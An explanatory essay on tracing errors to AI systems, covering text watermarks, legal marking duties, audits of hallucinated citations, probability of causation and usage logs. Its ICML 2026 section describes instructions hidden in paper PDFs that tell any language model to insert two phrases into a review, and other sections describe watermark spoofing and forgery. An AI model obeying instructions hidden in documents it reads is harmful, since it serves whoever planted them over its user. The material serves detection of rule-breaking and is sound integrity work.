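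Plain text has no place to store metadata. Word and PDF files do, but when a lawyer copies text from a chatbot into a brief, the chatbot's record is not copied with it. The brief could then have a valid record showing that the lawyer's word processor created the file on a certain date, with no mention of the chatbot.

### Why a missing mark proves so little

A text can lack a readable mark for many reasons. A person may have written it. The system that wrote it may not mark its output, or someone may have edited or translated the result. Metadata can disappear when a website re-saves an uploaded file. A checker with the wrong key may also miss a mark that is there, since a test for one company's watermark cannot find another's.

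Finding a mark can be much stronger evidence that AI wrote a text than finding no mark is that a human did. Suppose the chance that AI wrote a text is 50% before the check, and the checker wrongly finds a mark in 0.01% of human texts. By Bayes' theorem, the chance after the check then depends on the share of AI-written texts that still carry a mark the checker can read.

| AI texts with a readable mark | Chance of AI if the checker finds a mark | Chance of AI if it finds none |
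|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.95% | 44% |
| 60% | 99.98% | 29% |
| 95% | 99.99% | 5% |

A positive result is nearly conclusive in every row. A negative result would clear an accused author only if almost all AI text carried a readable mark, which is far from true today.

A watermark cannot guarantee that AI-generated text will stay detectable. Schnell observes that watermarks are subject to the same limit as every other detector, which is set by the total variation distance between machine and human text. Watermarking increases that distance by moving the machine's text further from what people write, and with a long passage the distance can come close to 1, the maximum. But text that someone has reworded may be much closer to ordinary writing, and Schnell cites experiments by Sadasivan and colleagues in which paraphrasing substantially reduced detectability. Chakraborty and colleagues found that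 when some difference survives, more text can still reveal it. A lightly edited fifty-page report is therefore much more likely to keep a readable mark than a reworded paragraph.

The EU Code acknowledges that checks on plain text may give "misleading or low-confidence results", and it lets companies restrict such checks to verified experts with a legitimate need. Its examples include universities, regulators and the police, but not courts or the people accused. A university might therefore be able to run a test that a student can't repeat. The university can at least ask for a signed result containing a hash of the tested text, a timestamp and an identifier for the checking tool. The student could then use the hash to verify that the university tested the right essay.

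### Marks that point to the wrong source

A watermark has to survive small edits to be useful, but this also lets someone change what a text says while the mark still points to the original system. Researchers call doing this deliberately piggyback spoofing. In an example from *DualGuard* (2025), someone inserted harmful content into text from a watermarked Llama model, and the checker attributed the whole passage to the model.

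A disputed detail has little effect on the score. Suppose the 200-token passage above, with 100 green tokens, contains a genuine 16-token citation with 8 green tokens. The lawyer replaces it with an invented case, and about 4 of the new tokens happen to be green. The total falls to 96 and *z* falls from 8.2 to 7.5, which is still overwhelming evidence of the mark. But the false citation is entirely the lawyer's, and a client or court that read the result as proof that the chatbot invented the case would blame the wrong party. This can happen without bad faith, since people routinely edit AI drafts and make mistakes when they do.

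Outsiders can also forge watermarks. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes attacks in which an outsider learns enough about the favoured words to produce text that passes the check, although the marked system did not write it. Signed metadata is harder to fake because the forger needs the private key. Under the Code, companies should keep those keys confidential, except for systems that run on a user's own machine and cannot hide a key there.

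In *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a partial remedy, a system that puts two signals into every token. One signal survives edits and the other breaks when the visible text changes, so a checker can return "intact", "tampered" or "no watermark". In their tests on two language models, the system caught tampering more often than the other methods they compared. In a dispute over a false citation, an "intact" result would suggest that the citation stands as the language model wrote it. A "tampered" result shows that someone changed the passage, but not whether the citation was wrong before the change.

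### Hidden instructions at ICML 2026

So far the mark has depended on the company that makes the AI system. The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a large AI conference, did without the company's help by putting the signal into the document that a rule-breaker would give the AI.

Under ICML's reciprocal review policy, nearly every paper must have an author who reviews other submissions (Library Learning Space, 2026). For 2026, the organisers surveyed researchers and then offered two rules for reviewers. Policy A banned language models (LLMs) entirely, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers, according to ICML's *LLM Policy*. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

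*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers then built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. They later searched the reviews for the phrases and had a person inspect every match to make sure the reviewer wasn't simply mentioning the hidden instruction.

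ICML found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A, and deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool for using a language model in more than half of their reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were the designated reviewers for papers of their own. ICML rejected those 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, without further review. The other 108 reviewers had no such paper. The rejections also penalized any co-authors, who may have had no part in the reviews.

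Agarwal and colleagues used a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a paper co-written by Nihar Shah, who was ICML's scientific integrity chair. An accusation on this scale would have been reckless with an ordinary detector. Rao, Kumar and colleagues argue that searching for words AI tends to favour is unreliable because one reviewer may habitually use a word that is rare among reviewers in general, and would be falsely accused after every review. A randomly drawn phrase avoids this problem. Suppose the organisers draw one phrase from a set of *N*, and a human-written review contains *k* of the phrases in that set. The chance that the drawn phrase is among them is *k* / *N*, however the reviewer writes, because the draw does not depend on the reviewer. The organisers can cap the false-positive rate by ignoring any review that contains too many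 of the phrases.

Drawing two phrases makes a coincidence far less likely. A dictionary of 170,000 phrases has about 14 billion possible pairs, so the chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion. Even if a long review contained 100 of the phrases, it would contain 4,950 pairs, and the chance of a false match would be about one in three million. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review, across all those under Policy A, at 0.0001. Rao and colleagues tested over ten thousand reviews and got no false positives.

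The method misses a great deal because it works only if a reviewer gives the PDF to a language model and pastes the answer without much change. It was publicly known for almost the entire review period, so careful rule-breakers could avoid it. In Rao and colleagues' experiments with models of 2024 and early 2025, the best version of the mark, a random fake citation, appeared in 98.6% of generated reviews. Over 94% of marked reviews kept the mark after another model paraphrased them. Shortly before the ICML deadline, the success rate was over 80% for most of the leading models. If everyone who broke the rule had pasted the output unaltered, an 80% rate would imply roughly 1,000 offending reviews rather than the 795 detected. If some people rewrote the text, the true number is higher by an unknown amount.

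The phrases were enough evidence in this case largely because the reviewers had accepted the rules in advance. The phrases show that a language model read the paper and contributed some text, but not whether it wrote the whole review or tidied a reviewer's notes. Under Policy B, that difference could decide whether the reviewer had done anything wrong. Under Policy A it did not matter, because any such use broke the rule. The exception for spelling checkers caused no trouble, since a tool that is given only the review never receives the hidden instruction. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had to prove only that a reviewer had used a language model in this way, without judging the reviewer's intentions or the quality of the review.

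That approach works poorly for a disputed error. A teacher could hide a phrase in an assignment sheet, but a judge who finds a false citation had no control over what the lawyer typed into a chatbot. And a match would show only that an AI had read the document, not who made a particular mistake.

### What the law makes providers mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and give people a way to detect it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*, on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A disputed brief or essay from earlier in 2026 may well carry no mark, because the chatbot's provider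 probably had no legal duty to add one.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance. Signatories generally mark images, audio, video and text in files with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text needs only the watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. So if a chatbot is asked for a supporting case and replies with one short paragraph, the reply can go unmarked even if the chatbot invented the case.

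Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, but Amazon, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the European Commission's list. Companies that have not signed must still mark output from systems they offer in the EU and show in some other way that their methods are adequate. For now, someone with a text of unknown origin may have to try one company's checker after another. Signatories must make their watermark checkers work together by 2 February 2027, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

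The exemptions limit how far marks can help trace errors. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines, published in July, exclude source code, so a faulty line in a program need not carry a mark. They also exclude single words, captions and data labels, as well as grammar correction, light polishing and translation. If a lawyer relies on an AI translation of a foreign judgment and the translation drops a "not", the law does not require the translation to carry a mark. Summaries do need a mark, as do paraphrases that change a text's style and meaning.

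The guidelines also state that marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. This protects privacy, but it also means a watermark cannot link a text to a particular user. Under the Act, students who use AI for their homework do not have to label their work, although the system's provider still has to mark what it generates.

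California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than one million monthly visitors or users. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in generated content, offer users a visible one and make a detection tool available, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it could help show that a photograph in evidence came from an image generator, but it doesn't help a court examining a false citation. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data in the content they distribute, and from 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must offer hidden disclosures on new models, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*.

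China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text as well as images, audio and video. They require a visible label in many cases and a hidden label in the file's metadata. A visible label at the end of a chatbot's answer is lost when a user copies only the paragraph above it. Under the Measures, the notice an online platform shows readers depends on the evidence it has. If the platform finds the hidden label, it must tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no hidden label but the uploader declares AI use, the notice should describe the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform detects other traces of AI, it can mark the content as suspected AI-generated. That last notice rests on much the same kind of evidence as a detector's score, and it can end up on something a person made.

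## Knowing the rate of AI errors without knowing the individual case

Researchers can estimate how many false citations AI has added to a large body of writing, even if neither the citations themselves nor any records show how each one arose. Similarly, epidemiologists usually cannot tell whether smoking caused a particular lung tumour, but they can compare how often smokers and non-smokers develop such tumours. For citations, researchers compare papers from before and after ChatGPT's release. The resulting rate is much harder to apply to one author than to a whole literature.

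### The Zhao audit

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from arXiv (preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (social science and law) and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The team looked only at titles and asked whether a work with each title exists:

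1. They searched for the title in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of scholarly works, and tolerated small differences in wording. This matched 95.1% of references.
2. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove references to non-academic material such as news articles. That left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The model extracted the remaining titles again, in case software had cut them out wrongly, and the team repeated the search. That left 1.54%.
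4. They looked up the rest on Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found the work itself or at least three records citing the same title. They called whatever remained "unmatched".

An unmatched reference may still be real, because the databases miss some works, especially in small or non-English journals, and software garbles some titles. These failures also happened before chatbots, and the unmatched rate stayed fairly stable until late 2022, so the team used that earlier rate as a baseline and attributed the rise above it to language models. They compared each month with November 2022 in a regression that adjusts for the cited journals and conferences, so that a shift towards obscure journals would not look like a rise in AI errors.

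| Collection | Excess over the baseline, August 2025 | Estimated extra false references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% of references | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The steepest rise began in mid-2024. For 2025, the team estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations, using a fitted growth curve for the last four months. They use "hallucinated citations" to mean this estimated excess and do not classify individual references. An editor who finds an unmatched reference in an arXiv paper from August 2025 therefore cannot look up whether it is one of the 3,353.

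The estimate assumes that the baseline stayed the same after 2022, which is not guaranteed. Databases may not yet have indexed the recent work cited in a 2025 paper, whereas they have had years to index the work cited in a 2021 paper. That delay could look like a rise in AI errors. The *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes a check that partly answers this worry. Eight students searched the web for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025. In all four collections, the share that did not exist was within roughly ten percentage points of the statistical estimate. This is fairly reassuring about whether the references exist, but it does not test who or what invented them.

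An error count without a baseline can be badly wrong. The first version of a paper by H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be found. In November 2026, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrected this to 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references among 9,012. The original software had garbled many citations when reading them from PDF files. A constant flaw of this kind would largely cancel out in a before-and-after comparison like Zhao's.

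Audits of the same archive can still produce very different rates. A study in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, flagged 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in PubMed Central papers, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, according to 林's (2026) interview with Topaz, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Zhao's excess of 0.27%, at about 51 references per paper, comes to nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, or some 24 times as many. Topaz's team had to label individual references, so it needed strict criteria and probably missed many. Zhao's excess may include other things that made references harder to match.

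### From an excess to a probability

The probability of causation is the chance that a suspected factor caused one particular case. If *b* is the baseline rate and *e* is the excess, then *b* of every *b* + *e* errors would have happened anyway. For an error picked at random, the probability that it belongs to the excess is

PC = *e* / (*b* + *e*)

This probability is above one half only when the excess is larger than the baseline, meaning the total rate has more than doubled. Zhao and colleagues use the same formula to compare groups of authors, with the third quarter of 2022 as the baseline. They chart their baselines without printing the numbers, but the arXiv chart covers rates from about 0.2% to 0.7%, which suggests a baseline of roughly 0.3%. With an excess of 0.39%, the probability that an unmatched arXiv reference from August 2025 is an AI error would be 0.39 / 0.69, or about 57%.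 If the baseline were 0.4%, it would be 49%.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report a baseline in *GHOSTCITE*. They ran software over 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences, and 16 research assistants then checked the 2,530 citations it flagged. They confirmed 739 as invalid, meaning that the work could not be traced or that the reference described a real work wrongly. On average, 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had at least one invalid citation, compared with 1.61% in 2025. The excess is 0.72 percentage points, so the probability of causation is 0.72 / 1.61, or about 45%. A paper from 2025 with an invalid citation is therefore slightly more likely to belong to the background than to the increase, even though the rate rose by 81%.

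The result depends on the choice of baseline. Yearly rates before 2025 ranged from 0.76%, which would give a probability of 53%, to 0.98%, which would give 39%. ChatGPT was also available in 2023 and 2024, so the average may include some AI errors.

Other counts imply much higher probabilities. *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026), from Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, reports that the share of Dutch papers with such citations has risen sevenfold since ChatGPT arrived. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) searched the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences for citations whose title did not exist at the cited location. They found none in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers.

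| Source of the count | Before | After | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 0.89% of papers | 1.61% | 45% |
| Cursor | 1 (relative rate) | 7 | 86% |
| The *Lancet* audit | 4 per 10,000 papers | 56.9 | 93% |
| Bienz and colleagues | 0% of papers | 3.7% | 100% |

The 100% is too high. If the 2021 proceedings were about as large as those of 2025, finding no cases would still allow a true rate of up to 0.85%, and a rate that high would lower the probability to about 77%. Some audits cannot give a probability. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated references at three language-technology conferences, but it covered only 2024 and 2025, so it has no earlier rate for comparison.

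Part of the spread comes from how strictly each team defines an error. Xu's team counted a wrong title given for a real paper about a method called AugMix. The wrong title appeared in 16 papers, and the team traced it to a faulty "cite" button on the website OpenReview. Leaving out such slips lowers the baseline and raises the probability that AI made the remaining errors.

The formula also assumes that AI is the only thing that changed. In the interview with 林, Topaz said the *Lancet* study shows a rise in fabricated references but does not establish the cause. He also mentioned paper mills, which sell ready-made papers, and changes in journals' indexing and review. Zhao's team found more hallucinated citations in arXiv subfields where more of the writing looks AI-generated, with a correlation of 0.44. That makes AI a very plausible main cause but does not rule out the others.

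The formula can also understate AI's part. In the 1980s, the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out that an excess counts only additional cases, while a harmful factor may also cause cases that would have happened anyway. Chatbots may now make some of the mistakes that people used to make themselves. If the human error rate at Xu's conferences had fallen from 0.89% to 0.6%, AI would account for 63% of the 2025 cases rather than 45%.

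### How the form of an error changes the odds

An average rate is the same for every false reference, but an editor can adjust it using the details of a particular one. Under Bayes' theorem, the editor multiplies the odds that AI made the error by a likelihood ratio, which is how often AI errors have a given feature divided by how often human errors have it. For example, if the odds start even and an invented title with invented authors is ten times as common among AI errors as among human errors, finding one raises the probability that AI made the error from 50% to 91%. A wrong page number in an otherwise correct reference would lower the probability from 50% to 17% if it were a fifth as common among AI errors as among human errors. These ratios are only illustrations, but researchers could estimate real ones by comparing false references that models produce in experiments with false references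 in papers from before ChatGPT.

Small mistakes are weak evidence of AI use because people make so many of them. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, Topaz's team cites reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals. Bienz and colleagues found misspelled names and missing authors in all the proceedings they examined, from 2021 as well as 2025.

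A real title listed with the wrong authors is much more suspicious. Bienz's team found no references with mostly wrong authors in the 2021 proceedings and 46 in those of 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, describes a reference with the correct title and venue but entirely wrong authors. The people listed were all prominent in the field, but they had written no papers together that year. Nature (2026) describes a similar case, in which the researcher Cabanac noticed a citation resembling one of his preprints. It named the wrong journal, and its identifier did not lead to the preprint.

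İlter calls such mixtures "chimeric" references, and nine of the 13 fabrications in the corrected audit were of this kind. Two of them carried the correct arXiv number of the work they distorted, so looking up the number would have seemed to confirm the reference. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes a detail with no source at all from a detail taken from the wrong real record. A person can easily make the second mistake by clicking the wrong entry in a reference manager, so an invented detail is probably stronger evidence of AI.

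An invented reference is even stronger evidence of AI use, but it is not proof. Xu's team found that a paper at a 2022 security conference cited "Heimdallr" as a paper from the proceedings of a 2021 conference. Those proceedings contain no such paper, but the citation predates ChatGPT. The team suspects that another untraceable reference may point to an internal or restricted document.

Authors can also copy an invented reference from someone else. Zhao's team found a growing number of works that appear on Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. An author who copies one of these may never have used a chatbot. If so, an accusation that the author used AI would be false, even though AI caused the error.

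Several false references in one paper raise the odds of AI involvement further, but by less than they would if each were independent evidence, because someone who fabricates one reference may well fabricate others. *Testing Our Foundations* found seven in a single paper. Xu and colleagues think papers with several invalid citations may be more likely to involve AI, but say they cannot attribute any individual case without direct evidence.

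Text left behind by a chatbot can be close to direct evidence of AI use. GPTZero lists a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference that cites "John Doe and Jane Smith". The names look like a model's placeholder, although a person could have typed them as a reminder and forgotten to replace them. In a paper whose authors had acknowledged using AI only for grammar, Bienz's team found a link ending in a tag that ChatGPT adds to the links it supplies. The tag is very strong evidence that ChatGPT supplied the link, but the cited work was real, so this case points to AI use without an error.

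These signs may become less useful as the tools improve. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested academic search tools that retrieve real papers before answering and found that they almost never invented a reference. Their remaining mistakes were copying small errors from databases and citing real papers for claims those papers don't support, which people also do.

### The doubled-risk test

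Courts used the probability of causation long before chatbots, in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), families blamed limb defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. About one baby in a thousand has such a defect even without exposure to the drug. The Ninth Circuit therefore required evidence that the rate was above two in a thousand among babies whose mothers took it, which would mean that the drug more likely than not caused a given defect. This is the same as requiring *e* to be larger than *b*. The court added that a smaller increase could be enough if other evidence tied the drug to the particular child's defect, for example by ruling out another cause.

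In a drug case, the mother can usually prove that she took the drug, but when a citation is false, whether the author used AI is often the fact in dispute. Xu's rates average over authors who used AI and authors who did not. If 20% of authors take references from a chatbot and the entire excess comes from them, about 4.5% of their papers would contain an invalid citation (0.89% + 0.72% / 0.20). The probability that AI was responsible for an invalid citation would be 80% for an author known to take references from a chatbot and zero for one known not to, even though the average is 45%.

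Proof that the author used AI for something would matter much less than evidence of what the author asked the chatbot to do. In Xu's survey, 87% of the researchers who answered the question used AI tools in their research. If the excess came from that whole group, the probability that AI made a known user's error would be only 48%.

### The bus company puzzle

If nobody can show how an error was made, the only evidence left is the share of such errors that AI makes. Lawyers call this naked statistical evidence, meaning a figure about a group with nothing to connect it to the person accused. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car into a parked vehicle at night. She could not identify the bus, but the defendant was the only company licensed to run a bus line on that street. Massachusetts's highest court ruled against her, although it accepted that "the mathematical chances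 somewhat favor" her account. In 1971, the law professor Laurence Tribe gave the example of a company that runs four-fifths of the blue buses in town. If a blue bus hits someone, there is an 80% chance that it belongs to the company, yet many people feel that this should not be enough to make the company pay. A false citation in a field where AI produces four-fifths of such citations raises the same problem.

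The case for relying on the rate is that all evidence is uncertain. A court may well accept an eyewitness who identifies buses correctly 80% of the time, and a tribunal that trusted the witness would make about as many mistakes as one that trusted the market share. In experiments the psychologist Gary Wells published in 1992, people thought the company about equally likely to be responsible under both kinds of evidence, but were much less willing to hold it liable on statistics alone. That reluctance may be a bias rather than a principle. A panel that refused to use the rate and always found "no AI" would be wrong in four cases out of five.

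The law sometimes decides individual cases from a rate. The United States compensates nuclear-weapons workers with cancer if the upper 99% confidence limit on the probability that radiation caused it is at least 50%. The government pays without finding anyone at fault, so a mistaken award does not blame anyone.

The best objection to relying on the rate of AI errors is that the rate doesn't depend on what happened in the particular case. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a bus company's market share has no causal connection to a particular accident. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher made the related point in 2012 that if the bus had belonged to a rival, an eyewitness would probably have said so, but the market share would have been the same. Likewise, the rate of AI errors would count just as heavily against an author who typed every reference by hand. If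 panels relied on it, authors would have less reason to avoid AI, because avoiding it would not protect them.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Each spectator is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher, so the organisers could sue all 1,000 and win every time, including against the 499 who had paid. If a panel relied on the 57% estimate for arXiv to blame AI for 100 unmatched references, it would be wrong in about 43 cases and could not tell which ones.

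The answer also depends on which group the panel puts the author in. Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv papers with hallucinated citations had senior authors who had published 62% fewer earlier papers than comparable authors. Small teams also had higher rates of hallucinated citations. A panel that used these figures could find against a newcomer and clear an established professor over identical references. The statistics may be accurate, but it would be unfair to treat inexperience as evidence of misconduct.

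When someone offers only a rate as evidence, there is also reason to ask what other evidence is missing. The legal scholar David Kaye argued in 1979 that a claimant who offers only statistics may have failed to look for something better, and that a court can take this into account. A university that could have asked a student for drafts, but relied on the share of AI-written essays in the class, deserves the same suspicion.

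These objections are strong when a finding would punish someone or damage a reputation, but weak when an editor is deciding whether to check every bibliography, because checking them all accuses nobody. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) estimates that about one in twenty papers at two major 2025 conferences contained at least two likely hallucinated references, and that automated checking cost about four cents a paper in one scan of a whole conference.

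## Records that show whether a machine was involved

A log made during the work can show where a particular error came from, which a detector's score or an average error rate seldom can. *SWE-chat* (2026) studied logged sessions between programmers and AI coding agents, using a security scanner to check the code before and after each change. When programmers left the work to the agent, a practice called vibe coding, the changes introduced 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when programmer and agent worked together and 0.12 when the programmer worked alone. If AI accounts for everything above the human-only rate, the probability that it is responsible for a given flaw is about 74% in a vibe-coded change (0.35 / 0.47) and 20% in a shared one (0.03 / 0.15). The log shows which figure applies. Both figures are rough, because programmers may give agents different kinds of work,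 and a scanner's warning is not always a real flaw.

### What a useful record holds

A record usually needs six entries to settle a dispute over a false citation. Drivers, insurers and manufacturers have long had similar disputes over whether a person or a machine was in control of a car.

| Entry | What it settles about a false citation | Counterpart in a car |
|---|---|---|
| System | Whether a chatbot, a legal database or a person supplied the case | Which automated feature was on |
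| Version | Whether anyone can test the same software again | The software installed at the time of the crash |
| Input | Whether the lawyer typed the case into the prompt | What the sensors detected |
| Output | Whether the case first appeared in the chatbot's answer | How the system steered and braked |
| Acceptance | Who put the answer into the brief | When the driver switched the system on or took over |
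| Time | What came first | Time stamps |

A record needs the input as well as the output. A log that holds only the chatbot's answers would contain the false case and seem to prove that the chatbot invented it, even if the lawyer had typed the name in first. The record also needs the software version, which is easy to overlook. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, cites a 2026 analysis of radiology AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 44.9% of which had received software-version updates. A hospital that records only the product's name may later test a different version from the one that misread the scan.

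The chatbot's provider often has the fullest log of inputs and outputs, but it cannot see what the user did with an answer after copying it into another program. An employer can connect an answer to its later use if it gives staff an AI tool that keeps logs. A user can delete a conversation, or edit a saved copy before showing it to anyone. Giving an outsider a hash of the log when it is made makes later edits detectable.

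Even a complete log from a law firm's own chatbot cannot rule out that a lawyer used a different one on a private phone. Like watermarks, records are therefore much better at proving AI use than at ruling it out. Cars mostly avoid this problem because the driver and the automation use the same steering and brakes, so one recorder can track both the driver and the automation.

### Who was driving

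Doherty (2021), co-chair of the UN working group on vehicle recorders, stated in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* that the recorders are meant to establish the cause of any crash and identify the status of the automated system and the driver. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering, already required one. The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020) treaty record. The recorder stores a time-stamped entry when the driver switches the system on or off, when the system prompts the driver to take over, and when the car detects a collision, among other events. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version that was running.

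Since 2017, section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act has required cars with highly or fully automated functions to store the position and time whenever control passes between driver and system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or the system develops a technical fault. After a crash, the car's keeper must give the data to other people who need it to make or defend a claim. The law requires deletion after six months, or after three years if the car was in a crash.

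In June 2026, a UN forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted global rules for automated driving in general, which also require a data recorder, according to UN News (2026). An official told AFP that the rules should enter into force in January 2027, CTV News reported. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* recommends time-stamped entries when the system switches on or off, leaves the conditions it was designed for, or falls back to a safe response. It also recommends storing continuous data on the vehicle's movement and sensors around a collision. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a correction proposed in April, would require camera images from seven seconds before a collision to seven seconds after it.

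The continuous data matter because the party in control at impact may not have caused the crash. Suppose an automated system fails to detect a stopped lorry, asks the driver to take over two seconds before impact, and switches off when the driver grabs the wheel. A recorder that stored only who was in control at impact would correctly show the driver, and anyone relying on that alone would probably blame the wrong party.

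### A rule that works by the clock

*Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report certain crashes if automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A crash can therefore be reportable even if the system switched off shortly before it. The order covers systems that do all the driving and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. An attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement, even if the system rejected it. The order took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its date of issue in April 2025.

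Under this rule, the crash with the lorry counts, and no one has to decide first whether the handover came too late or the driver should have braked. People can dispute the cause of a crash for years, so the rule depends instead on when the system was on or off, which a recorder can usually show.

A car at 100 km/h covers about 830 metres in the 30-second window, so the rule will include some crashes that had little to do with automation. A driver might switch the system off to leave a motorway and hit a post 25 seconds later while looking at a phone. The rule also leaves out a crash 31 seconds after the driver switched the system off, even if the system had steered the car into danger. These errors are tolerable because the rule only requires a report, which helps NHTSA find crashes to examine more closely, but the same window would be a poor way to decide who pays.

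The order also requires companies to report the most serious crashes within five days of receiving notice, even if that notice is an unverified customer complaint, news report or lawsuit. A company that cannot answer a question on the form must state why. If it later learns something new about whether the system was engaged, or what data exist, it must update a five-day report by the middle of the following month. A company that fails to report fully or truthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. Reports can still be wrong. NHTSA found that companies reporting under earlier versions of the order had classed driver assistance as fully automated driving, and vice versa.

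The method is harder to apply to documents. A crash happens at one moment, whereas a lawyer may write a brief over several weeks and use a chatbot on and off. A publisher could still check every reference that an author added while an AI tool was open, as long as nobody treated a false reference as proof that AI invented it.

### What the EU will require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. These systems include many used in hiring, education and the courts, and safety components of some products. The article sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where the log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified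 the result. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers of high-risk systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs under their control for at least six months.

These duties would generally not cover an ordinary chatbot that a lawyer uses for research, though they would cover a system designed to help judges research the law. In a European case like Ayinde, the Act might therefore not require anyone to log the lawyer's searches.

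The Act also requires providers to report some incidents whose cause is uncertain. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with the system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". It generally has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone died. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. Until it informs the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

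"Reasonable likelihood" seems to require less than proof that the system probably caused the harm, so a provider cannot withhold a report just because the origin is undetermined. But the provider makes the initial judgment, and it has an interest in finding the link unlikely. The American reporting deadline gives a company much less room to do this, but it also produces many irrelevant reports.

Companies do not have to keep the EU logs yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for systems embedded in products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The duty to report incidents covers the same systems, so in practice it should start on those dates too.

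### Medical reports that leave out the answer

Manufacturers, hospitals and patients report problems with medical devices to an FDA database called MAUDE. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports about devices that use machine learning. It classified 108 of them (25.2%) as potentially related to AI and 148 (34.5%) as having too little information to tell.

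There are enough unclear cases to change the conclusion. AI's share of the reports would be 25% if it played no part in any of them and 60% if it played a part in all of them. Leaving them out gives 38%, but that is a good estimate only if the unclear cases resemble the clear ones, and there is no particular reason to believe they do.

Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an older analysis of 266 reports to the same database over six years. Of the events, 82% involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, and 11% involved problems with the device, including its algorithms. If a technician takes a blurred scan and the software misreads it, both contribute to the error, and a report without the original image cannot show how much each contributed.

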